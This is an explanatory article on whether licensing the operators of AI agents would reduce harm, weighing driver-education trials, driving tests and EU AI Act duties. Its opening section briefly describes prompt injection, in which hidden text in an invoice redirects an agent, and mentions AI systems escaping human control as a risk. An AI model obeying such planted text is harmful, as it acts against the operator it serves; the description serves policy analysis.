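# Does licensing the operators of AI agents reduce harm? What driver licensing evidence shows

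## What would it mean to license someone to run an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act on a person's instructions, for example by editing files, sending messages or spending money. Some writers have proposed that people should need a licence to run one, as they do to drive. Driving offers useful evidence because governments have licensed drivers for generations and researchers have counted the crashes. They find that driving courses do little to prevent crashes, but that licences granting privileges in stages clearly reduce crashes among the youngest drivers. Whether those results would hold for AI agents depends on what the person running an agent does and how a licence would change that.

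### One task, from instruction to action

For example, a bookkeeper at a small firm might give an AI agent access to the firm's invoice folder and email account, then tell it to find every invoice more than thirty days overdue and email the customer a reminder. The bookkeeper is the operator, the person who gives the agent its task and access and who should supervise it. The company that built the agent is not the operator.

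The AI model inside the agent cannot open a folder or send an email by itself. It produces text, some of which is a request to use a tool. The harness, which is the program around the model, carries out or blocks each request and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request. So the model requests a list of files, then the contents of one invoice, and so on, perhaps through dozens of requests, until it has drafted a reminder. Because nobody can take back a sent email, the harness may then show a permission prompt, which asks the operator to approve or refuse one action before the agent takes it. The bookkeeper checks the address and the wording, and approves. After thirty such prompts, the bookkeeper may well switch on auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking each time.

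Several things can go wrong. The bookkeeper may have given the agent access to the whole company drive when it needed only one folder. The model may mistake a paid invoice for an unpaid one. An invoice from outside may carry hidden text meant to redirect the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. The permission prompt is often the operator's last chance to catch these problems before they do damage, and products differ widely in how they use it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that came under a permissions policy, and they found no way to switch this off. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote web browser, gave them no way to set permissions for that browser. Claude and Codex asked the user by default, but also appeared to use AI reviewers to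 check some actions. A single licence would therefore cover rather different jobs, since some operators would rule on every step and others would have almost nothing to rule on.

### Two kinds of licence

The simplest licence is a certification test that a person passes once to get full access. After passing, the bookkeeper could give an agent any task and access to any account. The alternative is tiered permissions, which let an operator's agents do more as the operator gains experience and keeps a clean record. The bookkeeper's agent might at first only draft reminders. Later it could send them, and after some months without trouble it could issue refunds.

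Graduated driver licensing (GDL) is the model for a tiered licence, and it has three stages. Learners may drive only under supervision. Intermediate drivers may drive alone, but with limits such as no late-night driving and no young passengers. A full licence lifts those limits.

Real proposals can mix the two. RealistSec's *The Autonomous License Compact*, which one individual published on the code-sharing site GitHub, would let unlicensed "apprentices" build and test agents in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no outside damage. Only a licensed operator could release an agent into live use, and the licence would require an identity check and a competency test. Like GDL, this gives newcomers a supervised stage. But it has no intermediate stage for individuals, so anyone who passes the test gets full access at once.

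### The "AI Driver's Licence"

A more detailed plan for a one-off test is *The AI Driver's Licence*, which the account joshua w posted on LessWrong, a forum where much writing on AI safety appears. *The AI Driver's Licence* dates from when OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus were the most capable AI models, and it covers users of "advanced AI systems" generally, rather than operators of agents in particular. It defines "advanced" by the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act, which includes uses such as health care and law enforcement. The bookkeeper's reminders would fall outside that category, however much access the agent had.

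Under the proposal, one class of licence would cover every system in scope. Applicants would prove their identity, take an online course on ethics and safety, and pass an online exam. The authors expect this to take roughly five to twelve hours altogether. An international body such as ISO, the standards organisation, would set the requirements. Independent organisations would issue the licences and governments would audit them. Companies offering advanced AI would have to check that each user held a licence. The authors want the licence to be cheap, ideally paid for by a sponsor. They would make it permanent, though they say a time limit might be wise if new models change what users need to know.

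They also considered but rejected having several classes of licence, like the separate ones for cars and lorries. They argue that types of AI model come and go too quickly, and that a single class is easier to adopt. They cite research on firearms which found that rules about who may have a gun work better than rules about which guns people may have. Yet they leave out background checks, the part of gun licensing that does most to determine who may have a gun. They accept that these checks make sense for firearms, but expect that for AI the expense, delay and public resistance would hold up the whole policy.

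The scheme has little in common with a driving licence, despite its name. In the authors' comparison, a British driving licence takes three to six months and costs about $2,000, including hours of practice on the road and a practical exam. The authors single out a different credential as a promising model, a certificate for researchers who handle data about people. The training provider CITI issues it after about five hours of study and an online test. The authors' requirements include nothing like the road test, so a candidate could qualify without ever having supervised an AI system at work.

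The paper aims to reduce harms from four catastrophic risks: malicious use, races between developers, organisational failures, and AI systems that escape human control. It predicts that a licence would help most with malicious use and organisational failures, but concedes that it would do nothing about existential risk and that a model may still behave unsafely when its operator is careful. The case for fewer organisational failures is reasonable, since a person who knows how these systems fail is more likely to notice a failure. The case on malicious use is much weaker, because a fraudster can pass an ethics course, and without a background check nothing in the application would expose them. The remaining benefits are the register of licence holders, which the paper suggests could help investigators after the event, and whatever deterrence comes from being on it.

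### How a licence could reduce harm

Whatever its design, a licence can reduce harm only by lowering at least one of four quantities:

**expected harm = operators × tasks per operator × chance of harm per task × severity**

Exposure is the amount of risky activity, which is the number of operators multiplied by the number of tasks each one runs. For drivers, the usual measure is miles driven. Risk per unit of exposure is the chance of harm per task, and severity is the average damage when harm occurs. The AI Act's definition of risk combines only the probability of harm and its severity, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). That suits judging one system, but judging a licensing scheme also requires exposure, because the scheme may change how many people run agents and how often.

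As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 operators each run 200 tasks a year, one task in 10,000 causes harm, and the average harm costs €500. Together they would run 200,000 tasks a year, causing 20 incidents and €10,000 of damage.

A licensing exam can reduce damage by keeping some people from running agents. Suppose 1,000 operators do equal amounts of work and cause 20 incidents between them. If the exam turns away 100 who are no more dangerous than the rest, damage and useful work both fall by a tenth. But if the 100 it turns away account for eight of the 20 incidents, damage falls by 40 per cent for the same loss of work. Making the exam harder to pass will not achieve this unless it measures something that predicts incidents.

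Licensing can also make people more skilled. A course that lowered the chance of harm per task by a quarter would reduce damage from €10,000 to €7,500 without stopping anyone from working. But the four terms are not independent. If the certificate also gives holders the confidence to run 40 per cent more tasks each, total damage rises to €10,500, slightly more than before the course, even though each task is safer.

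A licence can also limit what people do, which works even if nobody gets better at running agents. Suppose that 19 of the 20 incidents are misdirected emails costing €100 each, and the last is a mistaken payment costing €8,100. The total is still €10,000. A rule barring that last agent from making payments would prevent 81 per cent of the damage but only one of the 20 incidents. Such a payment is a high-stakes task, one in which an error is hard to undo or hurts people other than the operator. When a few such tasks cause most of the damage, the number of incidents is a poor guide to whether a scheme works.

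A certification test relies on keeping some people out and on what candidates learn while preparing, and it places no limits on those who pass. A staged licence starts with limits and lets operators build skill through practice while those limits hold. RealistSec instead presents the operator's licence as an upgrade that gives holders autonomous operation, higher usage limits and fewer guardrails. That would increase exposure and might increase severity, so the competency test would have to lower the chance of harm per task by more than enough to offset both.

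### What the law requires of operators

As of December 2026, no law in the EU, the United Kingdom or the United States appears to require a licence to run an AI agent. According to *The AI Driver's Licence*, China's rules require users to register under their real names. This identifies users but doesn't assess their ability.

Four British regulators agree that most AI agents fall within existing rules, according to Reed Smith's *Regulators turn their attention to agentic AI*. American law deals with operators mainly through liability. A person or firm may be liable for what an agent does within the authority they gave it, and Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) expects disputes to depend on practical matters such as the agent's permissions and credentials. The same firm says California's statute seems to reject the argument that an AI system's autonomy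 breaks the chain of responsibility. Liability gives operators a reason to be careful, but it doesn't require a minimum level of competence before they start.

The EU comes closer to a competence rule. Its AI Act avoids the word "agent" but still covers agents, as the podcast The Digital Transformation Playbook explains, and the same code can count as high-risk or not depending on its use. The Act puts its duties on "deployers", meaning people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority in the course of professional activity. (It also has the term "operator", but in a much wider sense that takes in manufacturers, importers and distributors.)

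Article 4 deals with AI literacy, roughly the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. The original version required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level" of literacy among staff and others who operate AI systems for them. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, relaxed this duty. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Firms must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) describes this as a binding obligation of means, meaning that a firm must make an effort but need not reach a given result. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the legislators' reasons, which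 were that a stringent duty would not suit every kind of firm and would weigh most on small ones. A certification test, by contrast, is meant to guarantee a level in each individual.

Article 26 is stricter and much narrower. It requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need (European Commission, *Article 26*). The Omnibus did not change that sentence, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The duty does not apply yet. It starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include ranking job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI under Annex I, which concerns products already covered by other EU safety law (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*).

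Of the four quantities, Article 4 targets the chance of harm per task, by improving skill. Article 26 also keeps some people out, because a firm may not assign oversight to someone who lacks the competence for it. But the firm itself judges who is competent, with no outside examiner and no certificate that an authority could withdraw. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. Neither article covers private use, because the Act exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. Someone who gives an agent free access to the family bank account has no duty under the Act to know anything about agents.

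## Does driver education reduce crashes?

A certification test would make operators safer partly through what they learn while preparing for it. Driver education applies the same idea to learner drivers. Researchers have checked its graduates' crash records since the 1940s. The usual American course gives 30 hours in a classroom and six behind the wheel. Learners take it before the licensing test, whose effect is a separate question because a test can keep people off the road without teaching them anything.

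In 1964 a reviewer of 30 studies reported fewer crashes and violations among teenagers who had taken a driver education course. But many of those studies compared teenagers who chose a course with teenagers who didn't, as Williams, Preusser and Ledingham explain in *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum* (2009). The teenagers who chose a course were probably safer drivers to begin with. When another team adjusted for intelligence and social class in 1966, the difference in collisions disappeared. Statistical adjustment can't account for traits that nobody recorded, such as caution, but assigning people to the course at random can.

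### The DeKalb County experiment

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, ran by far the largest randomised trial of driver education in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Its researchers listed more than 1,700 driving behaviours, asked safety experts to rate how much each one mattered, and built a course of more than 70 hours around the important ones. The course consisted of 32 hours in class, 16 in a simulator, 16 on a closed driving range, three on avoiding collisions and 3.3 on public roads, including 20 minutes at night (Lonero and Mayhew, 2010, *Review of the Literature on Driver Education Evaluation*).

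The researchers randomly assigned 16,338 high school students in DeKalb County, Georgia, to three groups balanced by sex, grades and family status. They gave 5,464 students the long course and 5,430 a short course, which had about 20 hours of teaching and one hour on the road and covered little more than the licensing test required. (Lonero and Mayhew describe the short course as closer to the standard 30 hours of teaching and six on the road.) The 5,444 students in the control group got no course from their school. The same specially hired instructors taught both courses. The project cost more than $4 million.

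Members of the control group could still learn from their parents or pay for lessons, and the organisers offered them insurance discounts if they passed a demanding road test. Nobody properly tracked how many of them prepared for the test. The experiment therefore compared a school course with whatever training families arranged for themselves. That is a fair comparison for a government deciding whether to provide a course, but it is a poor way to measure the effect of teaching.

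Students who took the long course drove better than the others in on-road tests. But over the next two to four years, 27.5 per cent of the students assigned to either course crashed at least once, compared with 26.7 per cent of the control group. The course groups also got their licences sooner. By the end of the course, or within six months of their sixteenth birthday, 87.3 per cent of them had a licence, compared with 84.3 per cent of the control group.

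These two gaps are about the same size. Dividing the number of students who crashed by the number with an early licence gives 31.5 per cent for the course groups and 31.7 per cent for the control group. This calculation is rough because some students got licences later, but it suggests that the courses changed how many teenagers were driving more than how well they drove.

### Why researchers disagreed about DeKalb

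Five research teams analysed the DeKalb data and reached conclusions ranging from harm to benefit, mostly because they counted different people. Those who compared crashes per licensed driver found that both courses helped for the first six months but not after that. Those who compared everyone assigned to each group, licensed or not, found no effect or a harmful one. Lund, Williams and Zador concluded in 1986 that students assigned to the long course were "at significantly greater hazard of crashing" than the control group.

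Counting only licensed drivers undoes the randomisation, because the lottery decided who got a course but the students chose when to get a licence. Control-group students who got one without a school course may have had more pressing reasons to drive, and they reported driving more per licensed driver. Their higher crash rate could therefore come from the extra driving. Williams and colleagues reject the comparison for this reason. Williams had co-written the 1986 analysis, so he was not a neutral judge, but the objection is sound. Peck (1996), in *Effectiveness of Novice Driver Education*, also stressed the choice of whom to count, and concluded that the training brought no safety benefit and raised teenage accidents through earlier licensing.

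The longer follow-ups were also hard to interpret. Smith and Blatt tracked the students' records for six years and found 6 per cent fewer crashes in the short-course group than in the control group, while the long course did less well. If teaching prevented crashes, 70 hours of it should have prevented more than 20 hours did. In 1990 Davis reanalysed the data and questioned the statistical methods behind some earlier results. According to Lonero and Mayhew, Davis found no difference between the groups after the first year, but Williams and colleagues list Davis's analysis among those that found harm. Both accounts could be right if the harm came in the first year, when the course groups had a head start in getting licences.

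### Earlier licences and more driving

Two smaller trials from the same period gave similar results. Roberts and Kwan (2001), in *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes*, combined them with DeKalb in a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. They used the risk ratio, the share of trained students who crashed divided by the share of untrained students who did. A ratio below 1 means that a smaller share of the trained students crashed.

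| Trial | Students enrolled | Crashed, with course | Crashed, without | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeKalb County, US | 16,338 | 27.5% | 26.7% | 1.03 (0.98 to 1.09) |
| Melbourne, Australia | 779 | 42% | 42% | 1.01 (0.83 to 1.23) |
| Christchurch, New Zealand | 848 | 16% | 14.5% | 1.10 (0.76 to 1.59) |
| All three | 17,965 | 27.7% | 26.8% | 1.03 (0.98 to 1.08) |

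DeKalb carries 92 per cent of the weight in the review's combined figure, so that figure mostly reflects DeKalb's result. The review adds more on how soon students get their licences. In New Zealand, boys who took the course got their licences an average of 111 days after enrolling, while boys left to make their own arrangements took 300 days. For girls, the figures were 105 and 415 days. DeKalb probably understates how much the course speeds up licensing, because its organisers accepted only students who already wanted a licence as soon as possible.

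A course can therefore make each mile safer and still lead to more crashes. Suppose researchers follow two boys for 18 months (548 days), and each gets his licence after the average delay for his group in the New Zealand trial. The boy who doesn't take the course has 248 days of driving alone, and the boy who does has 437. Suppose also that both drive 10 miles a day, untrained boys have 50 crashes per million miles, and the course cuts this by a fifth, to 40.

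**Without the course:** 248 × 10 × 50 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.124 crashes per boy

**With the course:** 437 × 10 × 40 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.175 crashes per boy

With these invented mileages and crash rates, crashes per boy rise by 41 per cent even though each mile is 20 per cent safer. The course would have to cut the risk per mile by 43 per cent to keep crashes per boy from rising. The rise in the real trial was much smaller and could easily have been due to chance. The trained students may have driven little in their extra months, or they may have been safer per mile, but the trial was too small to tell.

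In 1993 Louisiana began requiring 15-year-olds to take a 26-hour course, costing several hundred dollars, before they could get a licence. Anyone who waited until 16 needed only six hours. The number of 15-year-olds getting licences fell by about a third, and crashes per 15-year-old fell by 11 to 20 per cent, but crashes per licensed 15-year-old rose. The course seems to have prevented crashes by discouraging 15-year-olds from getting licences.

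Many American states reward people for taking a driver education course. NHTSA lists incentives such as fewer required hours of supervised driving, and in some states a teenager could get a licence at 16 with a course but only at 18 without one. Such rules would increase driving by the youngest drivers even if the teaching had no effect.

Extra driving may not be the whole explanation, though. Elvik and Vaa, whose work Lonero and Mayhew summarise, pooled 16 studies of driver education and found 4 per cent fewer crashes per kilometre among people who had taken a course. When they included only experiments, they found 11 per cent more. If courses made people safer but also led them to drive more, the experiments should have found fewer crashes per kilometre.

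### Courses for people who already drive

Courses for people who already have a licence are a cleaner test of teaching, because they can't lead to earlier licensing. A second Cochrane review, summarised in *Strong evidence that advanced and remedial driver education does not reduce road...*, covers 24 randomised trials, 23 of them American and one Swedish. Twenty dealt with remedial courses for people with poor driving records. The 15 trials that reported crashes had a pooled risk ratio of 0.98, with a confidence interval from 0.96 to 1.01, so the courses probably cut crashes by no more than 4 per cent and may not have cut them at all. The reviewers had data on close to 300,000 people for some outcomes and concluded that they could exclude "even modest benefits".

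Traffic offences did fall slightly, with a risk ratio of 0.96 (0.94 to 0.98), but the reviewers suspected bias because the trials were generally poor and there were signs that researchers had published favourable results more readily than unfavourable ones. Such publication bias would make the courses look better than they are, so it doesn't weaken the negative finding on crashes. The effect on injuries is less certain, because only four trials reported injury crashes and their combined risk ratio of 1.12 (0.88 to 1.41) is compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or serious harm.

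Akbari, Lankarani and colleagues (2021) reached much the same view in a later review of seven systematic reviews, *Is driver education contributing towards road safety?* They concluded that courses improve driving performance and slightly reduce offences, but don't reduce crashes or injuries. This is not fully independent confirmation, because the seven include both Cochrane reviews and *Effects of high school driver education on motor vehicle crashes* (Vernick, Li and colleagues, 1999), which drew partly on DeKalb and two of its reanalyses. Akbari and colleagues also describe a review of training for older drivers inconsistently, saying in one place that the training reduced crashes and in another that it had little or no effect.

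### Why teaching might not prevent crashes

The simplest explanation is that courses teach the wrong things. *Variation in Young Driver Training Requirements by State* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2024) attributes 75 per cent of novices' crashes to driver error, especially in detecting and responding to hazards. A short course has to spend most of its time on handling the car. Students mainly want to pass the test, and teachers may teach to it. In a Californian comparison of classroom and home study, the classroom students did better on the state's knowledge test, possibly because their instructors taught the test items directly.

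Roberts and Kwan worried about this in Britain, where the government was expanding a schools programme. The programme was a 50-minute talk that included no driving but a lot about how to take the test. They estimated that if it raised the share of teenagers with a licence by just 2 per cent, another 27 people might die or be seriously injured each year.

But the wrong syllabus can't fully explain why the long course in DeKalb failed, since Lonero and Mayhew describe it as strongly focused on perceiving hazards. The course may have needed more practice in traffic, because students spent only 3.3 of their 70 hours on public roads.

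Experience may also swamp whatever a course teaches. Novices' crash risk drops sharply over the first few months and the first few hundred miles, with or without a course, so a small head start could soon stop mattering. The brief benefit per licensed driver in DeKalb would fit this account, if it was real. A Swedish trial by Gregersen doesn't fit. He offered about 850 learners professional lessons coordinated with practice at home, and compared them with learners whom only family or friends taught. The group with professional lessons had more crashes in the first year and fewer in the second, and over both years there was no difference. Gregersen suggested that the new drivers had too much to think about at first. (He assigned people only roughly at random, and the Cochrane reviewers left his trial out.)

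Some training may do harm by making people overconfident. In another experiment, in 1996, Gregersen showed that skid training could raise drivers' confidence without making them more skilful. A driver who feels able to control a skid has less reason to slow down on a wet road. Elvik and Vaa favour a similar explanation for driver education in general, that better-trained drivers take less care than less skilled ones. Other reviewers have linked skid control courses to higher crash risk, particularly among young men. The evidence that skid training causes overconfidence is stronger than the evidence that overconfidence explains the failure of ordinary courses, most of which include no skid training.

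Some instructors instead try to teach drivers their limits. *Crash and Citation Records of Young Drivers with Skid Avoidance Training* (Farmer and Wells, 2015) tested a 90-minute course of this kind in Maryland. Students drove slowly in a car that the instructor could make slide, to teach them to avoid skids rather than rely on recovering from them. The researchers offered the course free to 1,481 randomly chosen teenagers but not to another 1,495. Those offered the course crashed at nearly the same rate as the others, 8.7 versus 8.6 times per 100,000 days, for a ratio of 1.01 (0.76 to 1.34).

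But only 234 of the teenagers took up the offer. Even if the course had halved their crashes, the crash rate among everyone offered it would have fallen by only about 8 per cent, far too little for the trial to detect. Farmer and Wells acknowledge that the trial therefore can't show whether the course works for those who take it. The low uptake does suggest that few teenagers want it. Studies of similar courses in Israel and England found that drivers saw more danger in speeding or drove more carefully afterwards, but better attitudes and skills have often not reduced crashes.

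### Evidence that courses help

The strongest evidence for driver education comes from statewide studies. *Driver education and teen crashes and traffic violations* (Shell, Newman and colleagues, 2015) covered 151,880 Nebraska teenagers who got a provisional permit between 2003 and 2010. They could qualify by taking a course, usually with at least 20 hours in class and five at the wheel, or by logging 50 hours of driving with an adult. Taking the course did not let them get a permit earlier, which removes one of the main problems with the older evidence.

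In their first year, 11.1 per cent of the course group crashed, against 12.9 per cent of the practice group. After the researchers allowed for sex, ethnicity, income, place of residence and age, the practice group still had 22 per cent higher odds of a crash and 24 per cent higher odds of one causing injury or death. The practice group also crashed more in the second year, but the gap was smaller.

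These teenagers chose whether to take the course, though, and the two groups differed. Those who took it lived in areas with a median household income of about $60,000, compared with $53,000 for the others, and were more likely to be girls and to live in towns. The researchers could adjust for these differences, but they had no information on personality or miles driven.

The offences give some reason for suspicion. In the second year, teenagers in the practice group had twice the odds of a drink-driving offence but only 14 per cent higher odds of a crash. Twenty hours of lessons that include a session on alcohol might halve drink-driving a year later. It seems more likely that cautious teenagers, or those with cautious parents, tended to choose the course. Farmer and Wells offer a small illustration of how that can mislead. The Maryland teenagers who accepted free skid training had 6.7 crashes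 per 100,000 days, and those who turned it down had 9.1. Anyone comparing just those two groups would have credited the course with a fall of about a quarter, though the rate for everyone who received the offer was no lower than the rate for those who didn't. (The accepters had only 12 crashes between them, so chance may account for some of the gap.)

Oregon's results have the same pattern. Teenagers there who took a course needed 50 hours of supervised practice, and the rest needed 100. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2014), in *Evaluation of Beginner Driver Education Programs Studies in Manitoba and Oregon*, compared 94,342 driving records and found that those who took a course had 4.3 per cent fewer collisions but 39.3 per cent fewer convictions. A modest difference in temperament could produce a 4 per cent difference in collisions. A smaller Oregon study, based on teenagers who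 answered a survey, found no significant effect on collisions or convictions. In *Evaluation of Beginner Driver Education in Oregon*, Mayhew, Vanlaar and Lonero (2017) conclude that the two studies support a verdict between neutral and cautiously optimistic, which seems right.

*Effect of Drivers Education on Traffic Safety* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger effect in Ohio, where anyone under 18 must take a course to get a licence. Those who took it as teenagers under 18 had about 70 per cent lower odds of a crash causing death or serious injury than people who waited until 18 and skipped it. But the younger drivers also faced limits on night driving and passengers that the older ones didn't, and the researchers say they couldn't fully separate the effect of the training from that of the limits. The comparison group had only 1,825 drivers. The standard error in the model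 implies that about eight of them had a severe crash, so a few more or fewer would have changed the result considerably.

Two other favourable findings are harder to attribute to self-selection. In California, Dreyer and Janke randomly assigned about 2,000 students to courses with or without practice on an off-road range, and found 33 per cent fewer crashes in the first year among those who used the range. This is evidence that the form of teaching can matter, but the trial had no comparison with students who took no course, and nobody measured how much the two groups drove. In Denmark, a new compulsory course introduced harder conditions step by step and stressed defensive driving. After 1986, crashes fell by 35 per cent among the drivers it affected and by 17 per cent among drivers aged 25 to 54. But anything else that changed for young drivers over the same years could have contributed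 to the difference.

### What the trials could have missed

NHTSA made the DeKalb experiment large enough to detect a difference of about 15 per cent in crash rates between groups. Cochrane's combined estimate is more precise because it merges the two DeKalb courses and adds the other trials. Based on its confidence interval, the courses are unlikely to have cut the number of teenagers who crashed by more than about 2 per cent. This is good evidence that school courses of the early 1980s had no sizeable overall benefit.

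The smaller trials prove very little by themselves. The New Zealand result is compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the share of students who crashed to a 59 per cent rise. None of the three trials was big enough to show much about the effect on deaths. Their main results also don't measure risk per mile, which a good course might lower even if total crashes stayed the same.

They are also old. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (2022) points out that DeKalb came before both graduated licensing and today's training standards. Where the law makes every teenager wait for a licence, a course can do less to put them on the road early. But modern courses don't always meet those standards. Auditors in Georgia, DeKalb's state, found that its teen driver programme was outdated and was not producing safer drivers, according to Streetsblog USA's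 *Does Driver's Ed Really Make Roads Safer?* (2025).

A new randomised trial in Pennsylvania should help answer this question. Its protocol, *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, describes a comparison of professional in-car lessons, online hazard training and an unrelated online safety course among learners aged 16 and 17 who are subject to graduated licensing. The researchers plan to follow them for six months after they get their licences. Each group has 333 learners, compared with more than 5,000 in DeKalb, so crash counts alone could reveal only a large effect.

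## Do driving tests keep dangerous drivers off the road?

Driving tests could prevent crashes even though driving courses do little, either by keeping bad drivers off the road or by making people practise until they are good enough to pass. Researchers can partly check whether people who fail are more dangerous than those who pass, because most people who fail eventually get a licence and their later crashes are recorded.

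### Do people who fail crash more?

Ohio's road test has two parts. Applicants steer around markers, and then an examiner scores them on turns, lane choice, following distance and similar skills. About 30 per cent of the 136,643 people under 25 who first took it in 2018 failed at the first attempt, but about 95 per cent ended up with a licence. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* found that each failed attempt was associated with 11 per cent more crashes in the first two months of driving and 8 per cent more over the first year. These figures are adjusted for age, time spent with a learner's permit, and local income and education. The score on the passing attempt had very little relation to crash rates.

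The link looks stronger in Australia, but the two results are closer than they seem. *Attempts at the practical on-road driving test and the hazard perception test* (Boufous, Ivers and colleagues, 2011) followed 20,822 drivers aged 17 to 24 in New South Wales. Those who had failed the road test at least four times had a 79 per cent higher crash risk than those who passed first time (confidence interval 20 to 165 per cent). Four failures at 8 per cent each compound to 36 per cent, which is well within that range.

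A single failed road test is only weak evidence that a driver is dangerous. In Ohio, new drivers from the poorest tenth of neighbourhoods had 79 per cent more crashes in their first year than those from the richest tenth. An applicant's address predicted crashes better than a failed test did, though few people would want to refuse licences because of an address.

### Hazard perception tests

A hazard perception test measures how early a driver notices trouble. Britain added one to its theory exam in November 2002. Candidates watch clips filmed from the driver's seat and press a button when they see a hazard developing. In one clip, a cyclist comes round a bend towards a parked car, and an oncoming car has to swing around the cyclist into the viewer's path. Candidates get up to five points for pressing early, but few or none if they wait until the danger is obvious. Software can disqualify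 anyone who presses constantly.

Wells and colleagues estimated in 2008 that introducing the test had cut new drivers' first-year accidents on public roads, excluding low-speed ones, by 11.3 per cent. Among those for which the driver accepted some blame, the estimated fall was 17.4 per cent. Helman, Grayson and Parkes (2010), in *How can we produce safer new drivers?*, call this "a major success story". The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because the researchers could be 95 per cent confident only that the falls were at least 0.3 per cent and 3 per cent respectively. Grayson also co-wrote the 2008 study and an earlier account of how the test was developed.

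If the benefit is real, most of it probably came from practice. Wells and colleagues found that the highest scorers had 15.6 per cent fewer accidents involving some blame than the lowest scorers. Replacing every low scorer with a high scorer would have cut accidents among all new drivers by less than that. Turning away weak candidates therefore can't easily explain a fall of 17.4 per cent, unless those who failed were far worse than the low scorers. Practice could explain it, because 96 per cent of candidates used special materials to prepare. Helman and colleagues also presume that the test worked by getting people to train.

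Australian results support the idea that these tests measure something relevant. Boufous and colleagues found that New South Wales drivers who had failed the hazard test at least twice had an 83 per cent higher crash risk than those who passed first time (27 to 163 per cent). Queensland's drivers took the test when they already held a provisional licence, so researchers could look at their crashes before and after it. Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015) report in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?* that drivers who failed were 25 per cent more likely to crash while on the move in the following year (6 to 48 per cent), after allowing for how much they drove. They had also crashed more before the test. The researchers used a statistical method to choose the pass mark that best separated the groups, which may overstate how well the test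 predicts crashes if they chose it using the same crashes.

Hazard perception seems to matter later in life too. Horswill, Anstey and colleagues studied 271 drivers aged 65 and over in *The crash involvement of older drivers is associated with their hazard perception latencies*. Drivers who responded more slowly to hazards tended to have had more crashes, although they reported those crashes themselves.

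### Simulators and attitudes

A newer approach is to test applicants in a driving simulator, as Ohio does in its licensing process. *Driving Skills at Licensure and Time to First Crash* (Walshe and colleagues, 2023) compared the simulator results of 16,914 drivers under 25 with their later crashes. Drivers in the best class had a crash risk 10 per cent below average. Those in the worst class, who drove dangerously in the simulator, had a risk 11 per cent above average, which made them about 23 per cent more likely to crash than the best class. The "Minor Issues" class was no different from average, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, where some of the researchers work.

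These gaps are small for a system that tracks several dozen measures of braking, steering and speed. Drivers licensed at 18 had a crash risk 16 per cent above average, a larger increase than for drivers in the worst simulator class. Medical Xpress (2023) discloses that one of the researchers, Flaura Winston, invented an assessment of this type and part-owns the company that licenses it.

Skill tests may predict so little partly because some dangerous drivers are skilful. West and Hall (1998), in *Accident liability of novice drivers*, studied 809 British learners and found that instructors' ratings of skill and hours of practice predicted who would pass the driving test. The study also measured learners' attitudes to breaking rules, and a summary from TRL, the British transport laboratory that published it, suggests that some drivers may have adequate skill but a high accident risk because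 of their motives. A candidate who likes to speed can easily keep to the limit for half an hour with an examiner in the car.

### How many safe drivers fail for each crash avoided?

Even a test that predicts crashes will fail many people who would never have crashed. Suppose 1,000 new drivers take a test and everyone who fails stays off the road for a year. New drivers under 25 in Ohio had 143 crashes per 1,000 drivers in their first year. For simplicity, assume that 143 of the 1,000 would each have crashed once, and call the other 857 safe.

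Sensitivity is the share of the 143 applicants who crash that the test fails, and specificity is the share of the 857 who don't crash that it passes. This example assumes a sensitivity of 35 per cent and a specificity of 71 per cent. Neither value was measured, but together they describe a plausible test. It fails about 30 per cent of applicants, as Ohio's does at the first attempt, and the people it fails are about 25 per cent more likely to crash than those it passes, as in Queensland.

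**Crashes avoided:** 143 × 0.35 = 50

**Safe drivers failed:** 857 × 0.29 = 249

**Safe drivers failed per crash avoided:** 249 ÷ 50 = 5

Turning away 30 per cent of applicants by lottery would also prevent crashes, so the useful comparison is between the test and a lottery.

| Method | Crashes avoided | Safe drivers failed | Safe drivers failed per crash avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery that fails 30% | 43 | 257 | 6 |
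| Plausible test (sensitivity 35%, specificity 71%) | 50 | 249 | 5 |
| Much better test (sensitivity 60%, specificity 80%) | 86 | 171 | 2 |

The plausible test avoids only seven more crashes than the lottery. The much better test would be worth having, but it requires that the people who fail be more than four times as likely to crash as those who pass. None of the tests above comes close to that ratio, and perhaps no test could, because who crashes in a given year depends heavily on chance and other people's mistakes.

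When serious crashes are rarer, a test fails many more safe drivers for each one it prevents. If only one new driver in 1,000 would have a serious crash, the plausible test would fail about 830 safe drivers for each crash it prevented, and even the much better test would fail about 330.

Most people who fail don't stay off the road for a year, because they retake the test. This means fewer safe drivers are kept from driving, but the test also prevents fewer crashes.

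### Screening older drivers

Older drivers provide a more direct test of screening, because many governments make them requalify for a licence they already hold. New Zealand required drivers aged 80 and over to pass a 20-minute road test every two years from 1999 to 2006. Drivers could retake it as often as they liked (Hoggarth, 2013), so researchers could follow people who failed and later passed. Among more than 39,300 drivers, each failure was associated with 33 per cent higher odds of an injury crash over the next two years (14 to 55 per cent).

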